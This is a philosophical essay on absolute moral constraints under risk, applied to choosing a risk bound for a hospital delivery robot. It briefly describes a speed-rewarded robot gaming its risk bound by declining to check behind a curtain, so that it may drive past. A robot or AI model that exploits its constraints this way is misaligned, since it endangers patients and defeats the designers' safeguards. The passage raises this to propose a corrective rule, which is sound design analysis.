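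Pruss (2022), in *Another thought on consequentializing*, finds it puzzling that a knowing violation is so terrible when a 1% risk of one can be tolerable. He guesses that a knowing violation is wrong because the person sets their will against a basic good, such as an innocent life, and that people do this when a violation is very likely but not when it is unlikely. This would explain what is wrong with a policy that meets an overall bound but has the agent enter a few rooms knowing that the patient is asleep.

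A rule based on intentions must still specify how much risk it permits. Under the doctrine of double effect, it is always wrong to harm innocent people intentionally, but it can be permissible to cause the same harm as a foreseen side effect. Huemer asks what the doctrine implies about intentionally harming someone who is probably, but not certainly, guilty. Its defenders have to choose whether to permit no risk that the person is innocent, any risk short of certainty, or risk up to a threshold.

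### Can a threshold be derived?

A common objection is that any threshold is arbitrary, since there is no obvious reason to set the limit at 0.1% instead of 0.2% or 0.01%. Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, tries to answer this objection by deriving a threshold from stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach at least one. For example, a ticket that pays $2 if a fair coin lands tails dominates one that pays $1 if it lands heads.

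Tarsney imagines that he has tickets to a game but vaguely remembers promising to help a friend paint her house that afternoon. Let p be the probability that he made the promise. The possible outcomes, from worst to best, are breaking a promise, painting without having promised, going to the game without having promised, and keeping a promise.

| Outcome at least as good as | Probability if he paints | Probability if he goes to the game |
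|---|---|---|
| Breaking a promise | 100% | 100% |
| Painting without having promised | 100% | 1 − p |
| The game without having promised | p | 1 − p |
| Keeping a promise | p | 0% |

Painting dominates if the promise is at least 50% likely, because p is then at least 1 − p and painting is at least as good in every row. If there is also a one-in-three chance that his team loses and he would have preferred to paint, the threshold falls to 40%.

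These thresholds are far too lax for serious harms. Tarsney acknowledges that a judge should not ignore a 49% chance that the defendant is innocent, and says that other principles could require more caution. The derivation also counts keeping a promise as the best outcome. If the hospital robot waits for a corridor to clear, it only avoids a wrong, so waiting is never as good as a quick trip without a breach. Waiting therefore doesn't dominate the quick trip at any risk of breach below 100%. Tarsney notes that this problem disappears if the agent is also uncertain about the background value of its options. But the threshold then depends on how uncertain the agent is and can be anywhere down to nearly zero, so a hospital can't derive a figure of 1% this way.

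### Two Skiers

The other main objection is that two acts can each be permitted separately even though doing both is forbidden. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) illustrates this with the Two Skiers case. Two skiers on separate slopes are each about to trigger an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can stop them only by shooting them. You accept a theory that requires you to kill deliberate attackers but absolutely forbids killing anyone who poses a threat innocently. You don't know whether either skier realises the danger.

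Suppose the threshold is 5% and each skier has an independent 4% probability of being innocent. You may shoot the first skier, and you may shoot the second. But the probability that at least one of them is innocent is

1 − 0.96² = 7.84%,

so you may not shoot both. If you treat the two shots as separate acts to avoid this result, a new problem arises when one bullet could hit both skiers. That single shot has a 7.84% risk and is forbidden, although two shots with the same result are allowed.

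Huemer argues that if each of two acts is permissible whether or not you do the other, doing both should be permissible too. A fixed limit on risk can conflict with this principle, because two acts may each stay within the limit but together exceed it. Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, proves more generally that the conflict affects any theory that has a fixed limit on risk and judges each act without comparing it with the alternatives, provided that small risks can add up and a series of acts has the same moral status as an equivalent single act.

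One reply is to apply the threshold to the whole series of acts, as a joint chance constraint does. Under this rule, after shooting one skier, you may not shoot the other. Huemer objects that this becomes absurd over many acts. Suppose courts convict only when the probability of innocence is at most 0.005%, a thousandth of the 5% threshold. After 1,026 convictions at that limit, the probability that the courts have punished at least one innocent person exceeds 5%, and they would have to stop convicting people.

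It is also unclear whose acts belong to the series. If each juror has a separate limit, a jury that has already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence needs about 99% certainty in its next case, while a new jury needs only 95%. A hospital faces the same question in deciding whether a daily bound covers one robot or all five. Extending the bound to every robot the manufacturer has sold would make it much stricter, even though nothing had changed for the patients on any one ward.

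Tarsney replies that each choice should be judged separately, so if you may shoot each skier, you may shoot both. He counts shooting both with one bullet as two choices if you could also have shot them separately. But if one bullet for both is your only option, you face a single choice with a 7.84% risk and may not fire. Tarsney admits that this result is very counterintuitive.

He also shows how hard it is to stop small permissions from adding up to a large one. The argument starts with an agent who may run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others, and changes one detail at a time:

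- A thousand agents each take such a risk, with different people in danger.
- One agent takes all thousand risks over her lifetime.
- She takes them all at once, by pressing a thousand buttons.
- She presses one master button that does the same thing.
- The master button is the only button, so she makes a single choice.
- The risks are linked so that exactly ten innocent people will die.
- She knows their names.

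No step from one case to the next seems to make a moral difference, yet in the last case the agent is permitted to knowingly kill ten innocent people to save 10,000. From the second case onwards, as long as the risks are independent, the probability that she kills at least one innocent person is 99.996%. Tarsney thinks the least implausible place for a defender of absolute constraints to draw the line is between making many choices and making a single one.

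That is awkward for the hospital, because the designers choose one policy for all 7,300 of a robot's encounters in a year. If the policy carries a 1% risk of breach per encounter, they can expect about 73 breaches.

### A limit for each person

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch proposed in 2008 that the threshold should protect individuals, so that no single person faces more than the permitted risk of having their rights violated, however high the total risk is. On their view, you may shoot both skiers in Two Skiers, with one bullet or two, because each has a 4% chance of being an innocent victim. The courts can also stay open, because each defendant's risk is small.

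The problem arises again when one person faces several risks, such as a patient who meets the robot ten times in a week, so a limit for each person also needs a stated time period.

Huemer's stronger objection is that the limit does not depend on how many people are at risk. He imagines a soldier with three ways to end a just war, each of which would save many times more people than it would kill. The limit on the risk to any one innocent person is 10%.

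| Tactic | Highest risk to any one person | Average number of innocent people killed |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot the enemy leader's brother, who may be a non-combatant | 10.1% | 0.1 |
| Bomb a building of 500 people, who are either all non-combatants or all combatants | 10% | 50 |
| Destroy one of ten cities of a million people, chosen at random | 10% | 1,000,000 |

The limit forbids only the first tactic, although it is clearly the least bad. The third will certainly kill a million people, but each person in the ten cities has only a one-in-ten chance of dying.

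A hospital can avoid such results by combining a limit for each person with a joint bound, as it might for the patient in the doorway. Courts can't do this, because any joint bound low enough to be meaningful would force them to close. A large fleet of robots has the same problem. The hospital could instead limit the expected number of breaches and let that limit grow with the number of deliveries, but it would then be accepting that some breaches will happen.

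### Ranking considerations

Another way to represent an absolute constraint is to give a violation infinite negative value. Martin Smith explains why this fails in *How to Model Lexical Priority* (2025). Suppose a doctor can cure a fatal disease with any of three medicines, which cause a fatal reaction with probabilities of 20%, 1% and one in 100 million. Multiplying an infinite loss by any of these probabilities still gives an infinite loss, so all three medicines count as equally bad and the doctor may choose any of them.

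Lexical priority solves this by comparing the most important consideration first, as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter. The doctor picks the medicine with the lowest risk of death and considers anything else only to break a tie. But exact ties are rare, as in a rulebook without thresholds, so in practice the agent has to minimise the probability of a violation no matter what else it gives up. You could not drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend's headache, because the drive adds a tiny risk of killing someone.

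*Moral priorities under risk* (Lee-Stronach, 2017) keeps the ranking but lets the agent ignore probabilities that are small enough, which makes the drive permissible. Smith shows that the result then depends on how finely you divide the outcomes. Suppose you may ignore risks below one in five million, and you take a painkiller for your friend from a pile of ten million pills, ten of which are poisoned. The risk of poisoning is one in a million, so you can't ignore it. But if you count each poisoned pill as a separate outcome, each has a probability of only one in ten million, and you can ignore all ten. Similarly, a robot allowed to ignore risks below 0.1% could ignore twenty separate risks of 0.05%, which add up to about 1%.

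Lee-Stronach proposes ignoring an outcome only if it is unlikely compared with the act's most likely outcome. Smith replies that dividing outcomes more finely can still change which ones can be ignored, and suggests ignoring outcomes that are sufficiently abnormal, however probable. Drawing a poisoned pill from a mixed pile is arguably no more abnormal than drawing any other pill, so you could not ignore it. Smith's proposal avoids the problem with the pills, but designers would need a measure of abnormality, which counting past breaches does not provide.

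Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, argues for building absolute constraints into advanced AI systems as a safeguard. A system that concludes it should kill millions of people is far more likely to have the wrong goals than to be doing what we would want. To allow for small risks, Barrington rounds the expected violation instead of the probability. Suppose a planner rounds the expected number of people seriously hurt to the nearest 0.01. A 0.4% risk to one person gives an expected 0.004, which rounds to zero, so benefits can justify it. A 0.4% chance of hurting a hundred people gives 0.4, which does not round to zero, so the planner rejects that option if a safe one is available.

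Rounding also helps when every option is dangerous. Risks of 6.1% and 6.2% to one person both round to 6%, so an agent can choose the 6.2% risk if it brings a large benefit, whereas under a strict ranking it would always have to choose 6.1%. To stop an agent from splitting one large risk into many small ones, Barrington suggests rounding more finely after the agent has taken some risk, which works much like a risk budget.

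### Capping the value of benefits

Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological absolutism and risk*, and Black (2020), in *Absolute Prohibitions Under Risk*, use ordinary expected utility instead, the average value of an act's outcomes weighted by their probabilities. They put an upper limit on what lesser benefits can be worth in total. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, saving lives is worth at most 100 points, however many lives there are, and killing an innocent person costs 1,000. A certain killing is then never justified. A risk p of killing is justified only if

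1,000p < benefit ≤ 100,

so the risk can never reach 10%.

For the hospital robot, this gives a penalty that also limits the risk it will accept. If no delivery can be worth more than 100 points and the penalty for a breach is 10,000, the robot never accepts a risk of 1% or more. A routine delivery worth five points justifies a risk of up to 0.05%. Unlike a plain chance constraint, this rule does not let the robot take the full 1% risk for a trivial gain.

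The cap has odd effects when benefits are large. Suppose saving one life is worth 50 points and each further life is worth half as much as the last, so the total stays below 100. Saving ten people for certain is then worth 99.9 points, while a 99% chance of saving a million is worth only 99, and an agent would have to choose the ten. *Absolutism and its Limits*, by Hawthorne, Isaacs and Littlejohn, rejects infinite values because no risk to a life could then be outweighed, but it also argues against bounded values.

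The cap also needs a moral justification, because it is unclear why one person's rescue should count for less when others are saved too. Lee-Stronach answers that the value of doing good can depend on not doing wrong. If a society secures its happiness by torturing a child, that happiness may do little or nothing to justify the torture, however many people share in the happiness. This supports discounting benefits that come from wronging someone, but it less clearly supports discounting the benefits of a delivery that carries only a small risk of a breach.

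Huemer draws the simplest conclusion, which is to give up absolute constraints. Under a soft constraint, a violation that is certain to occur counts against an act with a finite weight W, and a violation with probability p counts against it with weight p × W.

### From moral theory to a solver

Each of these positions has a rough formal counterpart.

| Moral position | Formal counterpart | Main difficulty |
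|---|---|---|
| Threshold for a whole series of acts | Joint chance constraint | Someone must decide whose acts count, and over what period |
| Threshold for each person | Separate bound for each person | The number of people at risk does not matter |
| Lexical priority, ignoring tiny risks | Rulebook with thresholds | The result can depend on how outcomes are divided |
| Bounded benefits | Penalty with a cap on benefits | Large benefits count for too little |
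| Finite weights | Ordinary penalty | No risk is ruled out |

Even where the formula fits, a solver may choose a plan that is wrong under the moral view. Suppose two routes both take twenty minutes, one with a 0.2% risk of a breach and the other with 0.9%. Under a 1% bound, a solver that scores only speed treats them as equal. Lee-Stronach's condition of moral dominance requires the safer act whenever two acts are otherwise equally good. Designers can satisfy it by making the solver choose the lowest-risk plan among those that are equally fast. But the solver could still use all of its allowed risk to save one second.

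Lee-Stronach's proof that fixed risk limits violate moral dominance concerns options above the limit. If the only choices have risks of 3% and 30%, a fixed limit below 3% forbids both, although the first is better. An ordinary chance-constrained solver has the same fault, since it returns neither option.

A threshold can also permit an act only because the agent is ignorant. Barrington describes Ronnie, who has an absolute duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. He is aiming a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is in position, firing would kill her, but many other people will die if he doesn't fire. If any other chamber is in position, firing would only frighten her, and nobody else is in danger. If Ronnie knew which chamber was in position, he ought not to fire in either case. Yet under a threshold above 1%, he may fire as long as he doesn't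 know, because a 1% chance of saving many lives outweighs a 99% chance of frightening Amber.

The hospital robot could exploit the same gap. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone is standing behind a curtain, and the bound applies separately to each situation the robot can tell apart. The robot is always allowed to drive past if it doesn't check, but if it does, it has to wait whenever someone is there. A robot rewarded only for speed therefore does better by not checking, even though a check would prevent the breach. Designers need a separate rule that requires the robot to check when doing so takes little time or effort.

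Counting breaches also leaves out recklessness. Many deontologists would say that endangering someone wrongs them even if, by luck, no harm results. Expected utility theory can't easily represent this, because it values each outcome without regard to how likely the other outcomes were. Some philosophers, including Tenenbaum (2017) in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, reject multiplying values by probabilities in deontological ethics. The robot's designers could define a breach as exposing someone to more than a set risk, whether or not the robot then comes too close.

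### Imposing risk on other people

The patients and visitors in the corridor did not choose the robot's risk bound. Sven Ove Hansson, whose procedure of hypothetical retrospection Kolker and colleagues automated, proposed in 2003 that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if and only if the exposure is part of a fair social practice of risk-taking that benefits that person. For example, drivers endanger pedestrians, but most pedestrians also benefit from road transport.

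Patients who get their medicine sooner may meet this condition. A cleaner who works in the corridor all day meets the robot far more often and may gain nothing from faster deliveries. A limit for each person can cap the cleaner's risk, but a solver can't determine whether the arrangement is fair. The hospital might have to change the arrangement, for instance by running deliveries when the cleaner is elsewhere.

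Philosophers also disagree about whether to judge a risk before or after its outcome. Suppose a robot brings 10,000 patients their medicine ten minutes sooner, and each patient has a one-in-10,000 chance of being knocked over and breaking a hip. Before the outcome, each patient might reasonably accept this risk. People take similar risks for themselves when they cycle to a shop instead of walking. On average, though, one patient breaks a hip so that thousands of others can save ten minutes each, and this is hard to justify to that patient afterwards.

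The dispute matters most for contractualists, who hold that a rule is right if nobody could reasonably reject it. Some contractualists judge a rule in advance by each person's prospects, including the risk that a per-person bound limits. Others judge it afterwards by what happens to the worst-off person, and a lower probability does not make the broken hip less serious. But applied strictly, this second view would forbid many ordinary activities, including driving on residential streets.

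### Who sets the number

None of the arguments above produces a risk bound for a hospital corridor. Philosophers use figures such as 0.1%, 5% and 10% mainly as illustrations, but regulators have had to choose actual numbers.

| Source | What it limits | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| UK Health and Safety Executive | A member of the public's yearly risk of death from an imposed hazard | 1 in 10,000 |
| US and European aviation regulators | Each type of catastrophic system failure in a large airliner, per flight hour | About 1 in a billion |
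| ISO 13849, performance level d | Dangerous failure of a machine's safety function, per hour | 1 in a million |

The aviation figure shows how much judgement can go into such a number. According to the European guidance, about one serious accident occurred per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of these were due to aircraft systems. This gave a target of one serious accident per ten million flight hours for all system failures together. The regulators then assumed, arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures, and gave each an equal share of the target. This method allocates risk by Boole's inequality, starting from a level of safety aircraft had already achieved.

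The British limits come from guidance published in 2001, which sets a higher limit for workers, one in 1,000 a year. An operator below the limit must still reduce the risk further unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The regulator generally treats a risk as acceptable without further action only when it is down to about one in a million a year. A robot held to this duty would not be allowed to use up its whole risk allowance to save a second.

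To apply these limits to the one-metre rule, the hospital has to know how often a breach leads to a death. Suppose a long-stay patient meets the robot twice a day, with a 1% risk of a breach each time. That is an average of 7.3 breaches a year. For the patient's yearly risk of death to stay within one in 10,000, no more than one breach in 73,000 can be fatal. For it to stay within one in a million, no more than one in 7.3 million can be. The hospital cannot work out how often breaches are fatal from the limit for safety functions, because that limit covers component faults, such as a failed brake, and not a person who sways towards a robot that is working properly.

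Other rules don't set a numerical limit. ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, requires manufacturers to set their own criteria for acceptable risk. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires that the risk remaining in a high-risk system be acceptable. Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024, the aim is for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A hospital could similarly require the robot to come too close to people no more often than a careful porter does. It could measure the porter's rate, but that rate may not be acceptable, and people may not mind a porter and a robot equally.

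The manufacturer is poorly placed to set the bound alone, because a looser bound makes its robot look faster while other people bear the risk. Barrington argues, on a related point, that society does not let even elected officials simply maximise expected value, so similar procedural limits should plausibly apply to engineers whose technology would affect all of humanity. For the corridor, the hospital could set the bound with representatives of patients and staff, and publish it along with the event and period it covers.

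Even then, a single bound may not suit everyone. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that when a decision affects someone whose attitude to risk is known, the decision maker should use that attitude to evaluate the effects on that person. Luc Bovens argues that it can be reasonable to be more cautious on another person's behalf than that person would be. On either view, the robot should keep a greater distance from a patient who asks for it. On Bovens's view, the hospital may also give extra room to a patient who says it isn't necessary.
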